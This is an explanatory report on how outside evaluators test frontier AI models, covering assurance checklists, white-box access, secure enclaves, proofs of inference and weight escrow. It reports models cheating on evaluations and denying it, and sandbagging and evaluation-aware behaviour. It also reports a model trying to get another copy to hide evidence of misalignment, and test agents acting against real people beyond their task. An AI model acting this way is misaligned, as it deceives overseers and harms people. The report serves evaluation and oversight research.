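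This wasn't a controlled comparison. AISI's testers may have been more skilled or had more time, and an attacker without inside information might never have found the same weakness. But a claim that safeguards hold should be true even against a well-informed attacker, because the safeguards' design could leak.

CAISI tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards under a new agreement that covered tests before and after release. OpenAI's system card doesn't include the length of the two governments' tests or their capability scores, so readers can't tell how much confidence to place in a result that shows no problems.

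Government access can also disappear for political reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The reported reason was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners (Reuters, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*). Meanwhile, the American evaluator METR, in partnership with Anthropic, published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day of its release.

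The administration reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's years of testing models before release did not guarantee it access to future models.

### The GPT-5 assurance checklist

METR spent three weeks before GPT-5's release assessing whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, mislead or sabotage them, or survive and copy itself without human help. METR concluded that all three were unlikely.

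METR mainly measured the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and on which its failures looked genuine, so the test was probably still hard enough to measure the model's limits.

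These results would be misleading if OpenAI had, for example, trained the model to hide its abilities. METR couldn't check this from outside, so it sent the company an "assurance checklist" asking it to vouch for the facts the conclusions depended on.

| What OpenAI told METR | What could have gone wrong if it was false |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | METR measured a weakened model |
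| No training had directly pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning | The reasoning looked innocent because training had cleaned it up |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute | METR missed an unusual jump |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | OpenAI's own tests had already found a problem |
| OpenAI knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance | METR's score was far below the model's best |

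METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. That seems right, because a company can stay vague in a press release, but a false answer to a specific written question is a specific lie that an employee or a later auditor could expose.

Still, the answers are testimony, and some of the wording is narrow. "No known evidence" covers only what the people answering knew, and "no direct training pressure" doesn't rule out indirect pressure. Outsiders also can't examine the exact wording. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions from the public report included further details and specific language from the checklist, but that none affected METR's conclusions or tone.

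METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. This time OpenAI also said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and had assumed they were true.

The dates in the same report show how rushed such a test can be, even when it nominally takes two weeks. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on the 11th. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report only two days after the warning and published on the 19th.

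OpenAI did not offer "zero data retention" on the versions of the model that showed its reasoning, which creates the same problem that kept ARC Prize from testing Fable 5. METR examined the reasoning in only 81 runs and found no sign of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). If the model had planned to hold back in 1% of runs, a sample of 81 would contain no example about 44% of the time. METR called this evidence weak and hoped to read the reasoning from all its main tests in future.

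### When the model cheats

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's own coding harness and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR (2026) reported that it still couldn't produce a reliable time horizon because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on its standard setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

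The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

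OpenAI's model was not the only one to cheat. AISI found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers therefore need the full record of what a model did, because neither its final score nor its own account is reliable.

White-box access probably would not have fixed METR's measurement. METR had already caught many cheating attempts, but it didn't have enough long tasks that the model attempted without cheating. Better access can't fully make up for tests that are too short or too easy to exploit.

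### Evaluation awareness

Apollo found that GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of more than 4,600 test runs, down from 8% for o3. Apollo also saw hints that GPT-5's awareness of being evaluated affected its behavior. In the runs where GPT-5 acted covertly, it was less likely to mention that it was being tested. This correlation fits the idea that GPT-5 behaved better when it suspected a test, but can't establish it, because the runs may have differed in other ways.

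Apollo and OpenAI came closer to showing cause and effect by editing o3's reasoning partway through a task and letting the model continue. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Editing may itself change a model's behaviour by making its reasoning unnatural, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two kinds of edit moved the rate in opposite directions.

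Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) uses these results to argue that outside evaluators need to see inside the models. Reading a model's reasoning reveals evaluation awareness only when the model puts it into words. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in its model Mythos Preview using probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. It found signs of this in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being evaluated in only 0.8%. If the probes are right, a tester who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the evaluation awareness.

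Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Some forms of misbehaviour then became somewhat more common. Outsiders can't run this test through a normal API.

Apollo wants evaluators to have, at minimum, access to the model's unedited reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and the relevant tools. If a developer suppresses the model's evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, Apollo says the company should give outside evaluators whatever access its internal testers used, unless it can show that the evaluators don't need it.

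Apollo conducts these evaluations itself, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its evidence is also stronger for some parts of the request than for others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow without revealing any activations. The case for access to activations rests mostly on Anthropic's analysis of its own models. Probes are also fallible, since a pattern that usually appears during tests could appear when a real user words a request oddly.

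A model that solves a hard problem without cheating has shown that it can solve it, whether or not it noticed the test, so Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. Awareness is a much bigger problem for claims that a model is harmless, because the model could deliberately fail a task or give a polite answer. Apollo's argument is strong for those claims, and it will get stronger if models mention their suspicions less often.

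### Security and engineering cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving deeper access. Every outside account gives attackers another possible way in, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions extra controls to prevent the theft of the model's helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

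Deeper access also requires someone to build the interface, vet the testers and answer their questions, often while the company is preparing a release. Companies may have few people who know how to do this, and those people may be busy.

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of the security risk. Testers could write and debug their code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one, or work on site when they need more flexibility. Giving testers access needn't be riskier than giving it to employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that shut off automatically, logs of everything a tester does, and a single liaison to reduce the burden on staff.

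These proposals still face an engineering problem. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of internal data would let a tester reconstruct the weights, and that nobody yet knows how to build an API that is flexible, comprehensive and secure all at once. But Anthropic has already built probes and steering tools for its own use, so letting outsiders use them safely would take less work than starting from nothing.

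Testers can cause harm as well. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything in their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests, before resuming most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

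No weights leaked, so the incident isn't evidence against white-box access in particular. But it does give developers a reason to inspect a tester's security before handing over a more dangerous version of a model. The cost argument is strongest for minor updates, where an expensive white-box test may add little.

### Why the final checkpoint comes too late

Even a perfect test just before release can prevent only the harms that come from release. Employees may have used the model for weeks by then, and a thief could have stolen the weights as soon as training finished. METR said that if it had found a serious risk of sabotage or self-replication in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access.

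METR's partial solution was to leave a margin. It judged that its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably also hold for a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected progress six months ahead and allowed for OpenAI having used similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. This gave a worst-case time horizon of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as a more cautious upper bound.

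The margin depends on progress staying near its trend, and METR said it could not rule out a sudden break. The forecast is also hard to check afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived in June, shortly after the forecast period, and its estimate was either well below 20 hours or far above, depending on how one counts the cheating.

Testing early checkpoints gives a developer more time to respond to the results, but the model may change before release. A developer that wants to support claims about both internal use and the public product needs to test both the early checkpoints and the release version.

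The hardest risk to catch is that training teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such obvious misconduct. But METR said it might become more concerned if a future model showed much less of it, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

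A clean result would then have two different explanations, and the finished model might look the same under both. METR considers it impossible to determine which is right through traditional testing before release, because that requires deep access to internal systems. AISI has also shifted its attention to earlier stages. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging during development.

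METR has begun testing models that companies are still using only internally. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways an "evil Claude" could get away with a rogue deployment. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to examine companies' internal incidents, whether their AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up their research. This would require access to the companies' records and staff as well as their models.

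## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

The dispute over data retention that kept ARC Prize from testing Claude Fable 5 is part of a broader problem in which each side has something to keep secret from the other. Developers won't give testers the weights, because a tester could copy them or lose them to a thief. Testers don't want to give developers their questions, because a developer could train its next model on them. Some questions, such as detailed ones about biological weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

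Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that, in practice, one side takes the risk. With closed models, it is usually the tester, who sends the questions to the developer's servers and relies on a contract or a promise not to log them. Developers may well keep these promises, but testers can't check. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs are two ways to rely less on such promises.

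### How an enclave evaluation works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. Two organisations that distrust each other can both put secrets into an enclave if they trust the hardware and agree on the program that will run there.

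*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a developer and a tester agree on the evaluation code. Each prepares a mock version of its secret material, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher writes the code using the mocks, then submits it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and when it may run. Both organisations read the code and sign it if they accept it.

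The hardware then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it loaded. At startup, the machine computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware to the evaluation program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The machine signs the hashes with a key held in its hardware, and each side compares them with the hashes of the code it approved.

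If they match, each side sends its encrypted material. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which a key server automates this step by releasing the decryption keys only to a machine that passes the check. The enclave then runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients, shuts down and erases the remaining data.

| Step | What it establishes | What the two sides still have to trust |
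|---|---|---|
| Both sides approve the code | Neither side objects to the program | Their own reviewers, who could miss a leak |
| The hardware signs an attestation | The machine loaded the approved code | The chip makers, and whoever checks the signature |
| Each side sends encrypted material | Only a machine that passed the check can decrypt it | The encryption and the handling of the keys |
| The test runs | The results come from the approved code and the supplied files | The developer to supply the right model, and the tester to supply a sound test |
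| Only agreed outputs leave | Nothing else left by the official route | The hardware to have no unofficial route |

Trask and colleagues point out that neither side has to trust the cloud company that hosts the enclave. They also don't have to use the chip maker's own service to check attestations, since anyone could run such a service. But both sides must trust the chip itself, because someone who extracted its signing key could forge an attestation for a machine with no protection.

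The developer also has to supply the right model. It could upload a weaker or better-behaved one, and every signature would still be valid. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists protection against swapped models as a possible feature of future versions of the technology.

### Two trials, in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested this process with Anthropic and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. OpenMined makes PySyft, software that lets researchers run code on data they can't see. The trial used a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. GPUs are the chips that run most large AI models, and the H100 was the first to support this kind of protection.

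Neither side risked real secrets. The test used GPT-2, a 2019 model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of AISI's confidential ones. The setup would have hidden AISI's questions from Anthropic, although Anthropic could read the code that fed them to the model.

Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner say the evaluation ran in "under two hours" once the files were in place, which is consistent with Trask and colleagues' figures but much less precise. These times are a poor guide to how long a serious test would take, because asking GPT-2 five questions is almost no work.

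Trask and colleagues say that GPU enclaves slow computation by less than 5%, so the hardware added far less delay than the 28 minutes people spent reaching agreement. Lawyers and security teams would probably want longer if real secrets were at stake.

Trask and colleagues' own list of open problems suggests that Beers and Toner were too optimistic in thinking that the largest models would need significant engineering but no further basic research. GPT-2 fits easily on one GPU, while a frontier model needs many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to study this kind of leak. They also had no way yet to hide the model's architecture from the tester, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter a lot for Claude, and they needed a way to schedule large jobs across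 many enclaves and agree on who pays.

A second trial, which Google announced in August 2026, used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers couldn't see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

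Testing Flash-Lite is a big step up from testing GPT-2. It shows that a leading developer's security and legal staff will let outsiders test a commercial model in an enclave. But calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is generous, because it is a small, cheap model from a generation well behind Gemini 4. The trial does not show whether the method would work for a model that needs a large cluster.

Google also owned the machines, so the testers relied on the enclave to keep their questions from the company that physically controlled the hardware. That is probably fine for ordinary benchmark questions, since Google would have little reason to break into its own servers to read them. But Isaac and colleagues also have cybersecurity and government tests in mind, and for those a tester might prefer a third party's data centre.

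### Proving which model gave an answer

Even a perfect enclave test doesn't show whether the public gets the same model. Fable 5 sometimes handed questions to the older Opus 4.8, and a less open company could make such a switch without leaving a record that testers could see.

A developer can use a cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) to show that a particular model produced a reply. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. When it later answers a prompt, it can also produce a proof that those weights gave that reply. The user's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge",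 meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without redoing it. A simpler method from computer science shows why this is possible. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose someone says that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

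A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 5,000, that is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If r is chosen at random and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime p, a C with even one wrong entry passes with probability at most 1/p.

A cheating prover must not know r before committing to C, or it could choose errors that cancel out. When a proof is made to be checked later, no verifier is present to supply random challenges, so the prover has to derive them from a hash of what it has already committed to. A real zkSNARK is much more complicated, partly because this simple check would require the verifier to have the weights.

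South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs for benchmark results, so that users wouldn't have to trust a developer's reported scores. The obstacle was speed. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still put the best proofs for language models at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing work from 2024.

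### FlashProve's speed and limits

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose 400 billion weights Meta has made public. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of those weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the computation FlashProve needs grows with the smaller number. The figures below come from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

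| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Maximum length of a request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof at that length | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

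An overhead of 72 times rules out proving every answer a company sends to its customers, but it is manageable for an evaluation. A test with 1,000 questions, each using the full 1,024 tokens, would take one H100 about two and a half hours to prove. The tester would have to download nearly 19 GB of proofs, but could check them in about 15 minutes by running 24 checks at once, if the checks don't slow each other down.

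Spot checks could cover ordinary use, because FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has answered. An auditor could pick 300 past requests at random and ask for proofs. If the company had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one of those answers turning up in the sample would be:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The company couldn't produce a valid proof for that answer. One H100 could prove all 300 in under an hour. The method works only if the company can't predict the sample, and it would probably miss a switch that affected only a few chosen users.

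The length limit is a much bigger problem than the cost. A request of 1,024 tokens is roughly 750 English words, which is enough for a multiple-choice question but far too little for the long software tasks that METR uses, or for a model that reasons at length before answering. The published results are also for an open model, so they don't show what the same proofs would cost for Claude.

The proof also depends on the software having no serious bugs. Anthropic's team used Lean, the program that checked the Riemann proof, to prove that the protocol has the properties it should. They wrote a slow checker in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind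 of gap between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

No one has formally verified the program that creates the proofs. A sound checker should still reject a false proof from a dishonest company, however the proof was made. The greater risk is to the company itself, because a bug in the program could leak information about the weights.

FlashProve's code is at least public. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system, Attestable, with a reported speed of 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a 31-billion-weight model. As of August, outsiders could not rerun that benchmark, and the company had not said which proof system it used, so nobody could review its security. People would have to take the proof system on trust, so it would not be much use for settling doubts about a company.

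Progress has been fast, so the 1,024-token limit may not last long. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving a model's whole response. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account from FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs of frontier models' answers as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Other ways to compute on secrets

FlashProve hides the developer's weights but not the tester's questions, which the developer must see to run the model and create the proof. Secure multiparty computation can hide both without relying on special hardware. It splits each secret number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. For instance, a developer could hide a weight of 6 by giving 41 to one computer and −35 to another. Neither share reveals the weight on its own, but the two computers can each do arithmetic on their shares and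 add the results at the end.

Addition is easy this way, but multiplying two secret numbers requires the computers to exchange messages, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* argues that such methods, developed to keep prompts private, can also provide verification with little added overhead. The private computation itself still has a large overhead, so an enclave is much more practical for a frontier model.

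*TOPLOC* describes a method that requires less computation. As a model generates text, the system records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which another company can check using a fraction of the computation needed to generate the text. This works well when several companies host the same public model. It is much less useful for a closed model, because the checker also needs the weights.

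| Method | Hides weights from the tester? | Hides questions from the developer? | Main thing to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip and its physical security | Agreeing on the code |
| FlashProve | Yes | No | The cryptography and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
| Secure multiparty computation | Yes | Yes | The parties not to combine their shares | Constant exchange of data |
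| TOPLOC | No | No | The checker | A fraction of the original computation |

A developer could also combine an enclave with a commitment. The enclave's code would confirm that the weights match a published commitment before the test starts, and the developer would later prove that its public answers came from the same weights. Together, these steps would show that the tested model was the released one, which outside evaluators cannot confirm today. The developer would need a new commitment for every update, but each would take only 39 minutes.

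### A valid proof of a bad test

All of these methods can show that a particular computation took place, but not that it was a good way to measure anything. OpenAI or ARC Prize could have attached a valid proof to GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, and a reader would still have badly underestimated the model.

Cheating creates the same difficulty. When METR tested the same model, it was unclear how to count the runs in which the model cheated, though nobody doubted that the runs had happened or which model had produced them.

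A developer could also run a test fifty times and publish a proof of the best result. With South and colleagues' method, a reader would know which model got which score on which questions, but not how many worse runs the developer had discarded or whether it had trained the model on the questions. An outside tester can prevent most of these problems by choosing the questions and fixing the number of runs in advance. The enclave trial's shared log also helps, because both sides can see every action taken in the project.

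The committed weights could be misleading. A developer that wanted to show its model lacks a dangerous ability could commit to a version it had trained to fail questions testing for that ability. The proof would correctly identify the version but wouldn't reveal how it was trained. A proof about the weights also doesn't cover the filters and account monitoring around a model, so it can't support most claims about safeguards.

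### Hardware attacks and leaks

Enclaves on ordinary processors have a long history of security flaws. Trask and colleagues list attacks that read data left over in a processor's internal buffers, and fault injection, in which attackers disturb the chip to cause an error they can exploit. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Trask and colleagues argue that finding these flaws made processor enclaves more mature and better trusted. GPU enclaves have had much less time for their flaws to be found, and were still in public beta during the 2024 trial.

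According to noze, the H100's stated protections also exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the enclave holds a frontier model's weights, because a government that wanted them could afford the equipment and experts needed for such an attack. The security of the test therefore also depends on the data centre's guards and locks.

Anthropic designed a system to protect its model weights and its users' data. Some AI chips don't fully support enclaves, so in this design a small trusted program on a separate virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the chip. Anthropic said that the features needed to share encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, and that until then it would rely on its computing providers to secure the buildings and some of the underlying software.

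That design protects Anthropic and its users more than it helps an outside tester, because the trusted program runs only code that Anthropic's engineers have reviewed and its server has signed. Anthropic was also exploring a version in which other organisations check the code and run independent key servers. This would greatly improve outside verification, because Anthropic could no longer decide alone which software counts as trusted.

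Secrets can also leak through the approved results. Weights are hard to steal this way because they are large. A 400-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight takes up about 200 GB. If each approved test could return at most 10 MB, a thief who filled every result with stolen weights would need 20,000 tests to copy the whole model. Anthropic has considered a similar limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold its unencrypted weights.

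Smaller secrets can leak much faster. Suppose a developer allows only total scores to leave the enclave, to keep the model's individual results private. A tester runs 100 questions and the model gets 70 right. The tester then repeats the test without one question, and the model gets 69 out of 99. If the model answers the same way each time, the tester now knows that it got the removed question right, and can do the same for the other 99. The two sides can limit the number of runs or add a little random noise to the scores, but both make the test less informative.

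### Investigation under pre-approved code

The approval step suits a fixed set of questions, since both sides can read the code once and run it many times, but it is a poor fit for an investigation in which each result suggests the next question. At the pace of the 2024 trial, 30 follow-up experiments would need about 14 hours of joint calls. The mock model doesn't help much, because researchers can use it to find errors in their code but it can't show the surprising behavior they are looking for.

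Both sides could instead approve a general program that accepts any prompt and returns the model's reply, up to a set total amount of text. The tester could then explore freely without showing the developer any prompts. For black-box work, this would be close to a private API. But the developer could no longer monitor the conversation for misuse, which would be a concern with a helpful-only model.

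White-box work is harder to approve in advance. A researcher looking for signs of deception in a model's activations may write dozens of small programs in a day, and any of them could leak information about the weights. OpenMined has been developing a way for researchers to keep their code private too. That would keep a developer from guessing what the researcher suspects, but it would also prevent the developer's staff from checking the code for leaks, so protecting the weights would depend almost entirely on the limits on output.

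The developer can also refuse to allow a study. Beers and Toner note that in deployments up to that time, the model's owner could approve or reject every research question. They want legislation that would require owners to allow some important research anyway. Without it, a developer worried about a particular result can prevent the enclave from starting by declining to sign the code.

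## Weight escrow and supervised research facilities

An outside test gives evidence about one version of a model, and that version may not stay available for long. Apollo Research suspected Claude Sonnet 4.5 of behaving better because it recognised tests. Anthropic was due to remove that model from its API on 30 November 2026, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of retirement dates. After that, outsiders can't rerun Apollo's tests unless Anthropic gives them access. According to the same list, Google will send requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 1 December, so a researcher's old script would keep running but return answers from a different model.

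Weight escrow would keep the old version of a model available. The developer deposits the weights with a trusted third party, who releases or runs them only on agreed conditions. In a supervised research facility, scientists come to study the weights, which stay on site. The third party holding escrowed weights could also run such a facility.

### From deposit to test

The developer would first publish a hash of the weights file, ideally on the day the model launches. The custodian checks that the file it receives has the same hash, then stores it encrypted. A contract lists the release conditions, such as the model's retirement, a dispute over a published result, a serious incident or the developer's bankruptcy. When one of these occurs, the custodian checks the hash again and loads the model. It then runs the test itself or lets an approved scientist run it, so the weights can stay with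 the custodian.

The weights alone are rarely enough to reproduce a result. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, count the system prompt, misuse filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware as parts of the system that customers use. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been deposited in escrow without its memory settings, evaluators would have reproduced the wrong ARC-AGI-3 score.

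*ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper about auditing companies that fine-tune models for others, shows how demanding a rerun can be even when the largest model has only 14 billion weights. Its supplementary archive contains 1,689 source files, but it lists 172 large checkpoint and state files only by location and hash. A reader can redo the calculations from the stored records, but rerunning the audits would require the missing files, the same versions of the models and data, and compatible GPUs and software.

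### What a hash proves

If two tests a year apart used files with the same hash, they used the same weights. With a standard 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10^77.

Model names give much weaker assurance. OpenAI has attached a code called a system fingerprint to some API responses, which is supposed to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt, settings and account the same. A dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024 varied least, but it still returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes.

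This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because the company hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and running a request on different hardware might change it. But an outsider can't tell a harmless change from an important one, whereas someone testing a deposited copy could at least rule out a change in the weights.

A hash doesn't show what the deposited model can do or whether it is the one customers use. A developer could deposit a tamer version, or no model at all. *Proof of retention*, a LessWrong post, points out that a lab could register and keep a file of zeros.

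The custodian could look for a mismatch by putting the same questions to the deposited model and the public one. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a method that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using just eight questions, so a crude swap should be easy to catch. Small changes are much harder. If the deposited model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and the public model 50% of the time, the number of answers needed from each is:

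n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance that the custodian notices the difference. To detect a gap of one percentage point (51% against 50%), the custodian would need about 39,000 answers from each model.

Even a clear difference might come from the filters or the hardware, and a developer that recognised the custodian's questions could tune the public model to match. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for more rigorous study of the limits of this kind of fingerprinting. Cryptographic proofs of inference would be stronger evidence once they can handle requests of a useful length. The chips that run the model could also eventually record hashes of the weights in their memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to five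 years away.

### Three uses for an old model

| Purpose | What the deposit must contain | Would the developer's own archive be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a published result | Weights, prompts, settings, tools and test software | Usually, if the developer reopens the model on request |
| Inspecting the model's internals | Weights, and software that shows activations and gradients | Yes, if the developer allows white-box work |
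| Preserving evidence after an incident | Weights, filters, system prompt and logs from the time | Doubtful, because the developer is under investigation |

The obstacle to reproducing a result is often getting permission to use a model that still exists. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Scientists could still study the model through the API, but no longer as part of ChatGPT.

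Inspection needs deeper access, but the scientist could get this access on the developer's own machines. A second copy of the weights would help mainly if the developer refused this access, or if the scientist wanted to work without the developer watching.

The case for keeping a copy of a model's weights outside the company is strongest after an incident. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

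A developer in that position should change its system quickly, but doing so may destroy the evidence. Depositing a copy in escrow first would let it fix the system without losing the old version. The copy would have to include the filters and logs, because investigators would otherwise struggle to tell whether the model, a filter or a setting was at fault.

### Existing commitments and commercial escrow

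No frontier developer appears to have deposited its weights with an independent custodian. One could have done so privately, but a secret deposit would do little for public trust in a capability claim. Weight escrow therefore has to be judged from the most similar existing arrangements.

Commercial escrow is the most familiar of these. *What is AI escrow*, a page from Codekeeper, which sells the service, describes deposits of model weights, version histories and training data that protect customers if an AI supplier fails or drops a product. The contracts and basic routine already exist. But these customers want a working product, and a supplier's failure is fairly easy to establish. "A serious dispute over a capability claim" is a much vaguer trigger for releasing a deposit, and a developer's lawyers could argue for months about whether it had been met. A leak of a frontier model would also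 do far more harm than a leak of ordinary business software.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing as good from other labs.

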